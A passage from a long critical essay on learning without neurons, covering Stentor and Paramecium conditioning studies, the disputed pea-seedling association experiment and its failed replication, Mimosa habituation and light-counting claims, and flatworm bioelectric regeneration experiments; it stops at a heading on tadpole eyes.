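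Ramdas and colleagues found that *Stentor* recovered more slowly when taps were spaced further apart. After an hour's rest, cells tapped every minute had regained about 70 percent of their responsiveness, and cells tapped every three minutes only 33 percent. In the circuit described above, wider spacing should speed recovery, because it leaves less inhibitor behind. A slightly more complicated circuit, with a chain of inhibitors that build up and decay at different speeds, can produce the slower recovery. Ellipse's *Single cells are capable of learning* describes a modeling study that also relied on fast and slow reactions, and *Engineering Basal Cognition* presents minimal gene circuits for habituation and for sensitization, in which a response grows with repetition.

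Adding inhibitors makes the memory richer but doesn't give the circuit a setpoint. The inhibitor builds up whether or not the cell contracts, so nothing in the circuit tracks the effect of contracting. *Stentor* seems similar in this respect, since Ramdas and colleagues found that cells more prone to contract did not habituate sooner.

Habituation is useful to *Stentor*. As *Habituation as optimal filtering* points out, a contracted cell can't feed, and ponds are turbulent, so a cell that contracted at every disturbance would go hungry. But cells can also habituate without any apparent benefit. In *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* (2020), Bonzanni, Rouleau and colleagues, including Levin, gave human kidney cells in a dish a protein that changes their voltage in response to light. With repeated flashes the voltage changed less and less, but the response recovered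 when the flashes stopped.

### Beatrice Gelber's Paramecium

Conditioning would be more impressive, because the cell has to connect two events. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber made the most systematic attempt to show it. *Paramecium* eats bacteria, so she coated a wire with them and repeatedly dipped it into the culture for 15 seconds at a time. Then she dipped in a clean wire and counted the cells that clung to it. The count was higher than before training and higher than in an untrained group. Dipping only clean wires had no such effect.

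Donald Jensen, another psychologist who worked with *Paramecium*, thought the training had changed the water. He found many bacteria left where the wire had been, and hungry cells might gather there with or without a wire. Gelber replied that she stirred the water between trials and that Jensen had used far more bacteria than she did. Katz and Deterline then repeated her experiment and got the same result, but it disappeared when they stirred the water vigorously after the last training trial.

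Gershman and colleagues explain the stirring result differently. Stirring spread the bacteria everywhere, so the wire no longer predicted food, and animals stop responding to a signal that is no longer informative. This is possible, but animals usually get repeated experience of food without the signal before they stop responding. *Paramecium* would have had to learn this between one stir and the next test.

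Gelber has better evidence. Trained cells didn't approach the wire in the dark, although any leftover bacteria would still have been there. Darkness might also change how the cells swim, so this isn't decisive. Gershman and colleagues conclude that she convincingly demonstrated conditioning. That seems a little generous, because neither comparison group in her first experiments got bacteria and wire at separate times. Someone could settle Jensen's objection by moving trained cells into fresh water and untrained cells into the used water.

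Hennessey, Rucker and McDiarmid (1979), in *Classical conditioning in paramecia*, avoided the problem of leftover food by using electric shocks, which make the cells jerk backward and spin. They played a vibration through a speaker before shocking single cells, and the cells increasingly jerked and spun during the vibration, before the shock arrived. Cells that got the vibrations and shocks at separate times showed no lasting increase. According to Gershman and colleagues, neither did cells that got the two at random times relative to each other. Shocks can alter the chemistry of the water, but the comparison cells were shocked too. This is stronger evidence than Gelber's, and the experiment is worth repeating today.

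Old conditioning results don't always replicate. *Learning in a simple biological system* notes that one study failed to reproduce conditioning in *Tetrahymena*, another ciliate. *Failure to classically condition G. dorotocephala and S. mediterranea flatworms* describes unsuccessful attempts to condition even flatworms, which have brains, using both the historical methods and stimuli better suited to the worms. In one of the newer tests, 18 worms got dim ultraviolet light followed by shocks, and their response to the light didn't increase over five blocks of training. A negative result in one setup doesn't show that an animal can't learn, because results can depend heavily on the setup.

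### Newer claims of conditioning

In 2019 De la Fuente and colleagues reported conditioning in amoebae, using an electric field as the signal. Money (2026), in *Cellular Autonomy in Evolution*, compares the experiment to Pavlov's work with dogs and says the amoebae learned to find food by its location in the field. Individual amoebae may prefer to crawl in different directions in such a field. The effect counts as conditioning only if it appears in cells that didn't already favor the direction of the food and is absent in cells that met the field and the food separately.

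Gershman's group has tried to condition *Stentor*. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* explains that the cells got a weak tap and then a strong one a second later, every 45 seconds. Over the first ten or so pairs, they became more likely to contract at the weak tap, and after that less likely. Habituation alone would not produce the initial rise, but sensitization might, since a few strong taps could make a cell more responsive to any stimulus. Whether the rise reflects conditioning therefore depends on how cells behave when the same weak and strong taps come far apart, and Refractor's account doesn't mention such a comparison.

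### Spaced training in human cells

People remember more from several short study sessions than from a single long one. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described this spacing effect in 1885, and *Molecular Determinants of the Spacing Effect* reports it in species from invertebrates to primates. Gelber found it in *Paramecium*, which still responded to the wire three hours after spaced training but not after training without long breaks.

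Kukushkin, Carney and colleagues (2024), in *The massed-spaced learning effect in non-neural human cells*, tested for the effect in cultured cells with an added gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. CREB, a protein involved in forming long-term memories in animals, controlled the gene. They "trained" the cells with drugs that activate the cells' internal signals, and used the amount of luciferase as a stand-in for memory. Four spaced pulses of the drugs produced more luciferase, for longer, than a single pulse of the same total length. The spaced pulses also did more to activate CREB and ERK, another protein involved in memory.

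One of the two cell lines came from a neuroblastoma, a tumor of immature nerve cells, so the kidney line is better evidence that the spacing effect doesn't need neurons. If the effect can arise inside a single cell, it doesn't have to come from connections between neurons.

The kidney cells responded differently to a drug given in two different patterns. *Humans, sea slugs, kidney cells* concludes more broadly that non-neural cells are "a lot smarter than we give them credit". But such a difference doesn't require learning. Dry soil also holds more water from four small waterings than from one large one, because much of the large one runs off. Whether the cells had learned anything would depend on how they later responded to the drug or to something associated with it.

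### Conditioning in simulated gene networks

Levin's proposal to train gene networks with timed drug pulses draws on simulations by Surama Biswas, Levin and others. The simulations use equations to describe how each gene in a network raises or lowers the activity of others. The researchers look for one gene that switches on a response and another that doesn't. They activate both together, then activate the second alone to see whether it now produces the response.

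A simple gene network shows how pairing two signals can change a cell's response. Signal A switches on the response, while signal B initially does nothing by itself. A gene, M, turns on only when A and B are present together, and its protein then keeps it on. While M is on, B can trigger the response without A, so one pairing is enough to train the network. If A and B arrive at separate times, M stays off and B still has no effect, so the network also passes the unpaired control.

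The simulated network doesn't pass every test of learning. One pairing conditions it forever, even if A turns up just as often without B, whereas an animal would learn that B is uninformative. Larger networks may do better, but a simulation only shows what would happen if the equations were right. In a living cell, protein levels fluctuate and cell division dilutes the proteins, either of which could erase M's memory. A modeler can also hold a gene at any level for as long as necessary, while a drug may affect a dozen other genes. Simulations can help researchers choose which pairs of drugs to try, but testing whether cells learn this way requires giving the drugs to living cells, with a comparison group that gets them at separate times.

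### Whether this is learning

According to Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, Ignacio Loy of the University of Oviedo and colleagues argued in 2021 that there is no irrefutable evidence that "learning" in organisms without neurons is even remotely similar to what cognitive scientists study. Irrefutable evidence is too much to ask of any experiment, but the doubt about similarity is reasonable. Animals do more than connect two events that occur together. In an effect called blocking, a rat that already knows that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the tone adds no new information. Even Gershman and colleagues regard it as an open question whether single cells learn in such sophisticated ways.

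Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims reply by comparing cognition with embryonic development, which biologists also studied successfully without agreeing on a definition. In the 1960s Ernst Mayr thought it "quite futile" to look for matching genes in distantly related animals. Biologists later found that the *Hox* genes, which help lay out the body from head to tail, occur across much of the animal kingdom. Skeptics could be making a similar mistake about learning. But Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims warn that such discoveries are only a first step and doubt that they will transform cognitive science.

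The analogy justifies further research, and biologists have begun to compare the mechanisms of learning in single cells and animals. Rajan and colleagues found that a drug known to inhibit CaMKII, an enzyme involved in animal memory, impairs habituation in *Stentor* much as it impairs learning in animals. The drug also blocks some calcium channels, so inhibiting the enzyme may not be what causes the effect. Stopping protein production tends to weaken lasting memories in animals but strengthens them in *Stentor*. So far, *Stentor* seems to use some of the same molecules as animals, but in a different way.

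Both sides took part in a November 2026 workshop in Edinburgh, which Sims co-organized and where Loy was one of the speakers. The announcement, on McGivernLab's *Events* page, calls it an open question whether methods designed for animals can be applied straightforwardly to microbes.

### From memory to goals

Levin's account of the flatworm requires tissue to store a description of the finished animal. The single-cell experiments remove one objection to this account, that nothing without neurons can retain information for long. A slime mold stays habituated at least from one daily crossing to the next, and *Stentor*'s habituation can persist in the daughter cells after the cell divides.

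These cells retain a trace of what has happened to them, but a goal in Levin's sense also needs a setpoint. A setpoint doesn't require memory, since a thermostat has one without remembering yesterday's temperature. A *Stentor* cell that has stopped responding to taps does remember them, but no one has shown that it aims at anything. Conditioning is closer to evidence of a goal because *Paramecium* reacts to the vibration before the shock arrives, although an old reflex with a new trigger would produce the same behavior.

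Dickinson's test for rats could be adapted to tell whether cells are acting on a learned expectation or from habit. An experimenter would train *Paramecium* to approach a wire for bacteria and then, with the wire removed, pair the bacteria with shocks. A comparison group would get the same shocks and bacteria at separate times. If only the first group avoided the clean wire when it was returned, those cells would be acting on what they had learned to expect there. If both groups still approached it, the approach would be a habit.

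## Plant learning experiments and their replication

Plants have no neurons, but unlike *Stentor* or *Paramecium* they consist of many cells. A plant that learned by association would show that tissue can learn without a brain, which is closer to Levin's claim about flatworms than any result from a single cell. The best-known attempt to show such learning used garden peas.

### Peas in a maze

Pea seedlings grow toward blue light. *Learning by Association in Plants* (Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues, 2016) tested whether they could learn that a breeze signals where the light will appear. Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe, and the experimenters could put a small fan and a blue lamp on either arm. In each training session the fan blew for 90 minutes, and the lamp came on for the last 30 of those minutes and stayed on for another 30. The seedlings had three sessions a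 day for three days. For one group the fan and lamp were always on the same arm, and for the other they were always on opposite arms. Both devices changed arms unpredictably between sessions, so only the fan's position predicted where the light would be.

By the fourth day the seedlings had grown to within about a centimeter of the fork. Some then got the fan alone, placed where their training had paired it with light in the arm opposite the one last lit. The controls got neither fan nor light, and all 19 grew into the arm last lit. Of the seedlings trained with the fan and lamp in the same arm, 8 of 13 grew toward the fan. Of those trained with the two in opposite arms, 9 of 13 grew away from it. If the fan had no effect, differences from the controls as large as these would be very unlikely (p = 0.0027 and p = 0.0017).

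A second experiment found the same pattern in seedlings trained during their normal daytime: 11 of 18 followed the fan, while all 10 controls grew toward the last light. Only 8 of 17 followed the fan when training fell partly in their night, and 3 of 15 when it fell wholly in their night. Gagliano and colleagues concluded that plants learn by association when light is normally available, and called their results "the first unequivocal evidence" of such learning.

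The low p-values come from comparing these seedlings with controls that all grew the other way. They show that the fan changed where the seedlings grew, but not that the seedlings used it as a signal. In both groups, following the training meant growing away from the last light. If the fan only disrupted the response to that light, about half the seedlings would have grown into each arm. Across the two experiments, 28 of the 44 daytime seedlings grew into the arm that matched their training. A fair coin tossed 44 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

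The seedlings trained at night provide some evidence that the fan didn't disrupt their response to light, because 12 of 15 grew toward the arm that was last lit even with the fan blowing. But that response may work differently at night, so this isn't conclusive. A better test would be to place the fan so that it points to the arm that was last lit. Nearly all the seedlings should grow there if they had learned, but only about half if the fan disrupted their response.

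### Markel's replication

In *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, Markel (2020) repeated the experiment with more seedlings and stricter scoring. Markel removed the fans and lamps, shuffled the plants, and waited in another room while an observer with no other part in the experiment recorded which arm each plant had entered. The fan made no significant difference in either group.

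| | Gagliano and colleagues | Markel |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and lamp on the same arm | 13 with fan, 10 controls; p = 0.0027 | 61 with fan, 60 controls; p = 0.335 |
| Fan and lamp on opposite arms | 13 with fan, 9 controls; p = 0.0017 | 42 with fan, 40 controls; p = 0.387 |
| Controls that grew toward the last light | All | A slight majority |
| Pea variety | Massey Gem | Green Arrow |
| Light before training | White fluorescent | Red and blue LEDs |
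| Fan's rated speed | 5,000 rpm | 10,000 rpm |
| Scoring | One experimenter scored and the one who had set up the test wrote it down | An independent observer |

Markel also had to exclude 197 of the 480 plants (41 percent) across all conditions. These plants had entered an arm before the test day, had not grown far enough into one by the end of it, or, in two cases, had grown into both. The exclusions probably didn't bias the result, because Markel applied the same rules to every group. But they suggest that the timing is hard to get right, whereas Gagliano and colleagues describe all their seedlings as reaching the fork on schedule.

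Markel calls the possible disruption "fan-induced amnesia" and tried to test for it by training some seedlings with the moving light but no fan, then adding a fan on the test day. The side the fan was on made no significant difference. But this test could reveal amnesia only if seedlings without a fan grew reliably toward the last light, and Markel's seedlings didn't.

### The dispute over the light

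Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues also base their reply, *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* (2020), on the unreliable controls. In Pavlov's experiments, food always made the dogs salivate. If light doesn't reliably make a pea seedling grow toward it, they argue, the seedling has little reason to learn what predicts light, so Markel's setup couldn't test for learning. They suspect stray light made the controls unreliable. Their own mazes stood about 20 centimeters apart in a dark room, while Markel's were close together in a small growth cabinet.

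Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning'*, accepts that the weak response to light made learning harder to detect, and that the crowded mazes let in more background light. But each seedling got most of its light from the lamp on its own maze. Markel thinks the surprising result is the perfect response in the original study. Researchers who study growth toward light usually shine it from one side for at least three hours. These seedlings got an hour of light at a time, mostly from above, after earlier sessions had lit the other arm. Seedlings of thale cress, a small plant common in laboratories, have barely begun to bend after an hour.

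This is a good reason to want the controls repeated, but it doesn't explain why all 29 daytime controls grew toward the last light. Markel could have learned more about the difference by leaving the lamp on one arm throughout. All 10 of Gagliano's seedlings grew toward such a lamp in a preliminary test. Markel told the journal's reviewers that a similar preliminary test had technical problems and untrustworthy data, and that including one in the study would have been better. If Green Arrow peas in Markel's cabinet had grown reliably toward a fixed lamp, stray light would be a poor explanation for the failure.

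Markel's result still counts against a strong effect of the fan. If 65 percent of the controls grew toward the last light, and the fan reduced this to 36 percent, the figure for Gagliano's trained seedlings, then an experiment with Markel's roughly 60 plants per group would find a significant difference more than 80 percent of the time. So either the effect was weaker in Markel's peas, or it depends on something that differed between the two laboratories.

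Fatima Cvrčková and a co-author suggest one such difference in *Associative learning in plants* (2021), which is that the seedlings grew under different kinds of light before training. The color of light early in life can change a plant's shape and its later responses. They add that if the effect depends this heavily on growing conditions, it may not matter much for peas in nature.

### Later attempts

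Paco Calvo, a philosopher of science who has argued that plants are intelligent, runs a laboratory at the University of Murcia that also took up the pea experiment. The laboratory got seeds and instructions from Gagliano's group. It intended to film the seedlings and to publish its analysis plan in advance, so that no one could choose the analysis after seeing the results. It criticized both earlier studies for using opaque mazes, which it says make it impossible to confirm or rule out learning. Pea shoots circle as they grow, so a seedling may enter an arm only because it was leaning that way when it reached the fork, and nobody can tell whether this happened without a film.

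In *A case study of learning in plants*, Ponkshe and Calvo describe their attempt to repeat the experiment. With two other researchers, they list 11 problems that anyone repeating it must solve, from germinating the seeds to designing the apparatus, and suggest solutions. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only Markel's attempt and records it as a failure. Ten years after the original study, no independent laboratory has reported a successful replication.

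*Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review of earlier plant conditioning experiments, most of them from the 1960s. The results were mixed, and no one had replicated any of the positive ones.

*Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants* (2025) reports that after a single training period combining ultrasound with drought, one stimulus could produce the gene activity typical of the other. This would be stronger evidence of learning if it didn't happen in plants that got ultrasound and drought at separate times. It also wouldn't confirm the pea result, because a change in gene activity is very different from a choice between two arms of a maze.

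### Getting used to being dropped

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves within seconds of a touch. Folding probably protects it from being eaten, but photosynthesis falls by up to 40 percent while the leaves are closed. A plant that kept folding at harmless disturbances would lose a lot of energy.

In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower* (2014), Gagliano, Renton and colleagues dropped 56 potted plants 15 centimeters onto foam. Each plant got seven series of 60 drops in one day. Leaves began to reopen after the first four to six drops, and by the end of training they had stopped closing. Plants in dim light, which have less energy to spare, habituated faster and reopened their leaves more fully.

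A plant might also stop folding its leaves because its leaf joints are tired. To test this, Gagliano's group shook the plants for five seconds after the drops had stopped working. The leaves closed again, about as much as those of an untrained plant after a single drop. The group gave the plants another series of drops ten minutes later, and the leaves again ended up open. *Learning in Plants* (Abramson and Chicas-Mosier, 2016) describes an earlier experiment that used gentler stimuli and had a similar result. Leaflets that no longer responded to drops of water still closed when a finger touched them.

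The psychologist Robert Biegler argued in 2017 that the evidence for habituation was insufficient and that the plants might be exhausted. Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski (2017) replied in *Plants learn and remember* that a plant too tired to close its leaves couldn't have closed them when shaken. This is a strong answer to the claim that the leaves couldn't move, but it doesn't rule out a change in the cells that detect movement, since shaking may stimulate different cells or the same ones more strongly.

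Gagliano's group also calls the response to shaking "dishabituation". In research on animals, that term usually means that a new stimulus restores the response to the old one, but these plants still ended up with open leaves when the drops resumed. The shaking test instead shows that habituation is specific to the stimulus, which is better evidence against fatigue than dishabituation would have been. Gagliano's group measured the leaves only after all 60 drops, so it could have missed a brief return of folding at the start.

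The same measurement is a bigger problem for the claim of long memory. Six days after training, plants in dim light still had open leaves at the end of a series of drops. But an untrained plant starts reopening its leaves after four to six drops, so a plant that had forgotten everything could have habituated again by the sixtieth. Gagliano and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that some plants didn't close fully on the sixth day and others reopened after only two or three drops, which suggests some memory. A repeat of the experiment could test this more directly by measuring the leaves after the first drop.

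They report that the habituation also lasted 28 days. Plants that had trained in dim light spent the four weeks in brighter light and then got a series of drops. Their leaves were about as open as at the end of training, but also about as open as after the first series, when the plants had had little chance to learn. The brighter light might have made an untrained plant reopen less, so the result could still reflect memory. Testing this would require comparing the trained plants with untrained plants of the same age in the same light.

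Experiments on roots can test whether fatigue explains a weakening response while the stimulus stays equally strong. In *Long-term root electrotropism reveals habituation and hysteresis* (2023), roots turned in an electric field and then partly relaxed. When the experimenters reversed the field after 17 hours, the roots immediately turned the other way, so they had clearly not lost the ability to respond.

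Short-term habituation is therefore the best-supported kind of learning in plants. Like habituation in *Stentor*, it needs no setpoint.

### Counting days of light

In *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, Vishton and Bartosh (2025) make the bolder claim that *Mimosa* may keep track of how many periods of light it has had. They kept 18 cups of plants in a dark tent and repeated a three-day cycle for 74 days. The lamps came on for 12 hours on each of the first two days and stayed off on the third. They measured the plants' movement by how much the camera image changed from frame to frame.

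The important period was the six hours before the lamps were due, when it was always dark. Average movement was 0.89 and 0.90 before the two lit days and 0.84 before the dark one, a difference of about 6 percent. The difference was absent in the first 12 days, when the plants tended to move more before the dark day. Vishton and Bartosh compare its gradual appearance to a learning curve.

Plants have internal clocks, so they might have been following a 72-hour rhythm without counting anything. To test this, Vishton and Bartosh shortened the days to 20 hours. The averages still fell in the expected order, but over six cycles the difference before the lamps were due to turn on wasn't significant (p = 0.415).

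Vishton and Bartosh then changed the length of the day at random after each cycle, from 10 to 32 hours. Over all 30 cycles, movement averaged 1.24 both before the first lit period and before the dark one. The predicted pattern appeared only for days of 12 to 24 hours, a range they chose after seeing the data. They suggest that the plants can't register shorter periods of light or remember longer cycles. That could be true, but the results are also consistent with the prediction being wrong.

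The plants in the 18 cups touched one another and the analysis combined them into one measurement, so the study effectively followed a single group, and it had no control group. Vishton and Bartosh defend the approach by saying that one talking pig is enough to prove that pigs can talk. But a 6 percent change in pixels is weaker evidence than a talking pig, and the combined measurement can't show which plants produced the change.

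Recent light could also explain the result. The plants had two lit days in a row just before the dark day, which may have changed their sugar reserves or the setting of their circadian clocks. Vishton and Bartosh reply that they know of no kind of fatigue that would take two weeks to appear. But the plants were about 10 centimeters tall at the start, and their response to the same lamps could have changed as they grew and shaded one another.

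A control group with lit and dark days in random order would help to settle this. Those plants would sometimes get two lit days in a row, but this wouldn't predict a dark day next. If they still moved less after two lit days, the cause would be recent light, not anticipation. Vishton and Bartosh themselves say that replication with more controls is needed, and that they have not conclusively shown that plants count.

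### A vine that sees and spruces that foresee

*Boquila trifoliolata* is a climbing vine from the forests of southern South America whose leaves often resemble those of the tree it is climbing. The ecologists Ernesto Gianoli and Fernando Carrasco-Urra described this in 2014, and nobody is sure how the vine does it. In 2021 Jacob White and Felipe Yamashita reported that it also copied plastic leaves. They put an artificial vine above living ones and found that leaves growing near the plastic differed in shape and vein pattern from other leaves on the same plants. Plastic doesn't have a tree's chemical signals or genes, so they proposed that *Boquila* can see, perhaps with lens-like cells on its leaves.

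Leaves on different parts of a vine also differ in age and in how much light they get, and both can affect their shape. White and Yamashita needed to compare their plants with vines growing in the same arrangement without plastic leaves, and ideally with others growing beside plastic leaves of a different shape. If the vine copies what it sees, its leaves should differ depending on which plastic leaves are nearby. Even that result would show only that the vine responds to the shape of nearby objects. The word "vision" suggests that the plant forms an image, but it might instead respond to patterns of shade or reflected light.

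In 2025 Alessandro Chiolerio, Gagliano and others reported that spruces in the Italian Dolomites had anticipated a partial solar eclipse. Using electrodes attached to three living trees and five stumps, they found that the trees' electrical signals became more synchronized hours before the eclipse, and that the change was stronger in the older trees. With a sample of only three living trees, that difference could easily be due to individual variation rather than age.

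Ariel Novoplansky and Hezi Yizhaq argued in 2026 that lightning was a more likely cause of the signals. A thunderstorm can disturb the electrodes on several trees at once, which would make their recordings look synchronized. Chiolerio's group could answer this by showing that the signals don't match the times of nearby strikes. Recording many trees during an eclipse in clear weather, and during storms without an eclipse, would be even more convincing.

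To anticipate an eclipse, the trees would also need some early cue. Gravity is an unlikely one, because the sun and moon pull in nearly the same direction at every new moon, and most new moons bring no eclipse. A change in the trees before an eclipse isn't enough to show that they anticipated it, since the timing could be a coincidence.

### Quotations and metaphors

Advocates of plant intelligence often cite famous predecessors such as Charles Darwin, who wrote that the tip of a root acts "like the brain of one of the lower animals". In 2024 the historian Sharon Kingsland and the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz accused these advocates of misusing historical sources, and Calvo and the biologist Anthony Trewavas replied. Accurate quotation matters to the history of the subject, but it wouldn't show that peas can learn.

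Scientists have also dismissed the subject too quickly in the past. *Plant cognition after Darwin* (2026) says that the bestseller *The Secret Life of Plants*, which claimed that plants enjoy Beethoven and can read minds, left scientists biased against research on plant cognition. That bias may have discouraged some good experiments, but it doesn't make the results of later ones more reliable.

Gianoli, who helped discover *Boquila*'s mimicry, argues that animal metaphors hinder plant science. Researchers who describe the vine's mimicry as vision, for example, are likely to look for eyes and may pay less attention to other explanations, such as airborne chemicals or microbes that carry genes between plants. Animal comparisons can also make plants seem like inferior animals, although plants, which can't run away, have solved many problems in ways that no animal has.

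The most useful parts of these experiments came from research on animals. Experimenters shake a *Mimosa* after dropping it to distinguish habituation from fatigue, using a method that psychologists had already worked out. A researcher who calls a response "conditioning" also has to show that it depends on the pairing of stimuli. The comparison with animals does harm when researchers use these terms without running the tests that go with them.

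### What failures in plants mean for cells and tissues

*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a 2026 review, suggests that disputes over plant intelligence are mostly about interpretation and wording, not evidence. This is true of some findings. For example, botanists agree that a wounded leaf can send a wave of calcium to distant leaves but disagree about whether to call this cognition. But whether a fan can guide a trained pea seedling is a question about evidence that agreeing on a definition of learning wouldn't answer.

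These studies have three different problems. Another laboratory repeated the pea experiment and didn't get the same result. In other cases the observation may be sound, but the experimenters left out a control that could rule out an ordinary cause. Sometimes the wording goes beyond what the observation could show. More replication would help with the first problem but not the other two, because a second laboratory could leave out the same control or use the same misleading word.

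| Claim | Comparison that would test it | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Peas learn that a breeze signals light | Trained seedlings with the fan pointing to the arm last lit | Learning by association is "universal" |
| *Mimosa* counts periods of light | Plants with lit and dark days in random order | "Enumeration" |
| *Boquila* copies plastic leaves | The same vines without the plastic, or with plastic of another shape | "Vision" |
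| Spruces respond before an eclipse | Storms without an eclipse, and an eclipse without a storm | "Anticipated" |

The failure to replicate the pea result removes what would have been the best example of associative learning in a multicellular organism without neurons. Anyone who cites the peas to make learning in flatworm tissue seem more plausible therefore needs another example. The failure doesn't show that plants can't learn, because Markel tested only one procedure in one variety of pea. It also has little bearing on whether *Paramecium* can be conditioned, which was tested in separate experiments with different controls.

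Even a successful replication in peas would have shown only that a body without neurons can learn, not that an animal's skin or muscle does. Plants and animals evolved multicellular bodies separately, and their tissues work differently. Plant cells have rigid walls and connect through different channels from the gap junctions in a flatworm.

Missing controls were also a problem in Gelber's first experiments on *Paramecium*, and can be one in experiments on tissues. The plant studies also show how easily a word like "anticipate" can turn a difference in timing into a claim about foresight. Under Morgan's canon, researchers would prefer a word that implies a simpler process.

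The plant learning experiments do not directly test Levin's claim that tissues have anatomical setpoints, because a plant could learn where light comes from without having a setpoint for its shape.

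## Experiments that change what a tissue builds

Experimenters can test whether tissues have anatomical setpoints by interfering with a tissue and seeing what it builds. Levin's laboratory has grown second heads on flatworms, extra eyes on tadpoles and partial legs on adult frogs, and has watched flatworms regrow heads that tolerate a poison. In *Bioelectric networks*, Levin (2023) treats regrowth as a larger version of the feedback loop that controls a single cell's acidity, except that cells joined by gap junctions share one setpoint.

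The main alternative explanation is that the tissue has two or more attractors and the intervention moves it from one to another, so nothing in the tissue need measure the anatomy. Often the intervention triggers a developmental process that the cells could already carry out.

### Why lasting change fits both explanations

Let *x* describe the rear end of a flatworm, with −1 for a tail and 1 for a head. A tissue with two attractors could follow the rule

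rate of change of *x* = *x* − *x*³

which takes *x* to −1 if it starts below zero and to 1 if it starts above. A tissue with a stored target *r* could follow the rule

rate of change of *x* = *r* − *x*

which always takes *x* to *r*.

Suppose a drug pushes *x* from −1 to 0.2 in the first tissue and changes *r* from −1 to 1 in the second. In both tissues, *x* settles at 1 and stays there after the drug is gone. If cutting off part of the new head lowers *x* to 0.4, *x* returns to 1 in both. A second drug could bring back the tail in both. So a lasting, reversible change that survives injury doesn't show that a tissue has a target. Other interventions do distinguish the two tissues.

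| Intervention | Two attractors | Stored target |
|---|---|---|
| Push *x* from −1 to −0.2 | Returns to −1 | Returns to −1 |
| Push *x* from −1 to 0.2 | Settles at 1 | Returns to −1 |
| Change *r* to 0.5 | There is no *r* to change | Settles at 0.5 |

The evidence would therefore favor a stored target if an experimenter could measure *r* before the tissue started building and predict the result from it, or could set *r* to intermediate values and get intermediate anatomy. The case would be stronger if the tissue also reached the same anatomy by new routes after kinds of damage its ancestors never experienced.

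None of these observations would be decisive. Something can predict an outcome without being a plan for it, as dark clouds predict rain. A system with only two settings can still have a target, as a thermostat with one day setting and one night setting does. A stored target also has to be stable, so it is itself an attractor of whatever system stores it. For it to function as a target, some process must also compare the anatomy with it.

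### Flatworms with two heads

*Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (Durant, Morokuma and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on cloned flatworms. The researchers cut off the worms' heads and tails and kept the trunks for three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. Octanol leaves the worms' tissues within a day of their return to plain water. After three weeks, the researchers counted a worm as two-headed if it had at least one eye at each end, and then they cut the worms again.

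| Worms before the cut | Treatment after it | Result | Worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Octanol | 25% two-headed | 593 |
| One-headed after octanol | Water | 23% two-headed | 155 |
| One-headed after octanol | Octanol again | 24.5% two-headed | 439 |
| One-headed after octanol | SCH-28080 | 1% two-headed | 100 |
| Two-headed | Water | 100% two-headed | 100 |
| Two-headed | Solvent only | 100% two-headed | 102 |
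| Two-headed | SCH-28080 | 34% one-headed | 102 |

The drug SCH-28080 blocks an ion pump and makes the cells more negative inside. The worms it restored to one head stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting.

Chance doesn't explain the two-headed worms that Durant and colleagues produced. In an earlier experiment by Levin's group, one of 15 worm fragments sent into space grew two heads, and critics argued that such worms might arise without any treatment. In reply, *Space travel has effects on planarian regeneration* cites 17 years of observing many thousands of worms of this species in the laboratory. Even if one in 15 fragments grew two heads spontaneously, Durant and colleagues' 593 fragments would have produced about 40 such worms, and they got about 150.

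After the octanol treatment, 72 percent of the worms looked normal, and Durant and colleagues at first thought the treatment had not affected them. The genes they checked were active in the usual places, and the dividing stem cells were where they normally are. Yet about a quarter of these worms grew two heads when cut again in plain water, as late as eight weeks after the first cut. In terms of the example above, *r* seems to have changed while *x* stayed at −1. This result is the best evidence from the four experiments that a tissue holds information about its future anatomy separately from its present anatomy.

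But a plan for two heads should produce two heads every time, and these worms produce them only a quarter of the time. Under the paper's own model, they seem to have lost a plan rather than acquired a new one. In the model, a signal travels from front to back in a normal worm and stops the rear wound from growing a head. Octanol leaves the worm with an altered tail voltage that blocks this signal, so after each later cut, head and tail compete and the outcome is random. Neighboring pieces of one worm could indeed turn out differently.

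Durant and colleagues also used a dye to look for a readable state in the worms' cell voltages. In normal worms, head cells are less negative than tail cells. In treated worms that looked normal but later grew two heads, the tail was less negative too (p = 0.025). The difference was there before the cut, so it could be the setpoint that Levin is looking for. However, the analysis covered only worms that later grew two heads, not treated worms that regrew one, so it can't establish whether the voltage predicts what a worm will grow or only shows that it has been in octanol. On the paper's model, the voltage would show only that a worm has about a one in four chance of growing a second head. The dye also reached only about the outer 50 micrometers of the worm, and the relevant cells may be deeper.

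The drug results show that voltage probably helps cause the outcome. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that a treatment that makes cells less negative can give normal fragments two heads, while SCH-28080, which changes voltage in the opposite direction, can leave fragments with none. These opposite effects would occur whether voltage controlled anatomy by degrees, like a dial, or moved it between distinct states, like a switch. Octanol doesn't affect only electrical signalling, because the gap junctions it blocks carry small molecules as well as electric current.

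A simple local rule could explain why two-headed worms keep regrowing both heads. Suppose each bit of tissue has a direction that points to the nearest head, and a wound grows a head if the direction beside it points toward the wound and a tail if it points away. In a trunk cut from a two-headed worm, the directions point outward at both ends, so both ends grow heads, and no cell needs a description of the whole animal. This rule is hard to reconcile with another of Durant and colleagues' results, that the two-headed form recurs when the worms reproduce by splitting in two. If a worm splits near the middle, the direction in each half points away from the wound, so the wound should grow a tail.

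Nerves are another possible carrier of the information. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), a group that includes Levin, built a computer model of how flatworms assign heads and tails, and their tests of its predictions suggested that the nervous system is one source of instructions. If nerves carry most of the information, the experiment is weaker evidence about tissues without neurons than it first appears.

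### Extra eyes in tadpoles

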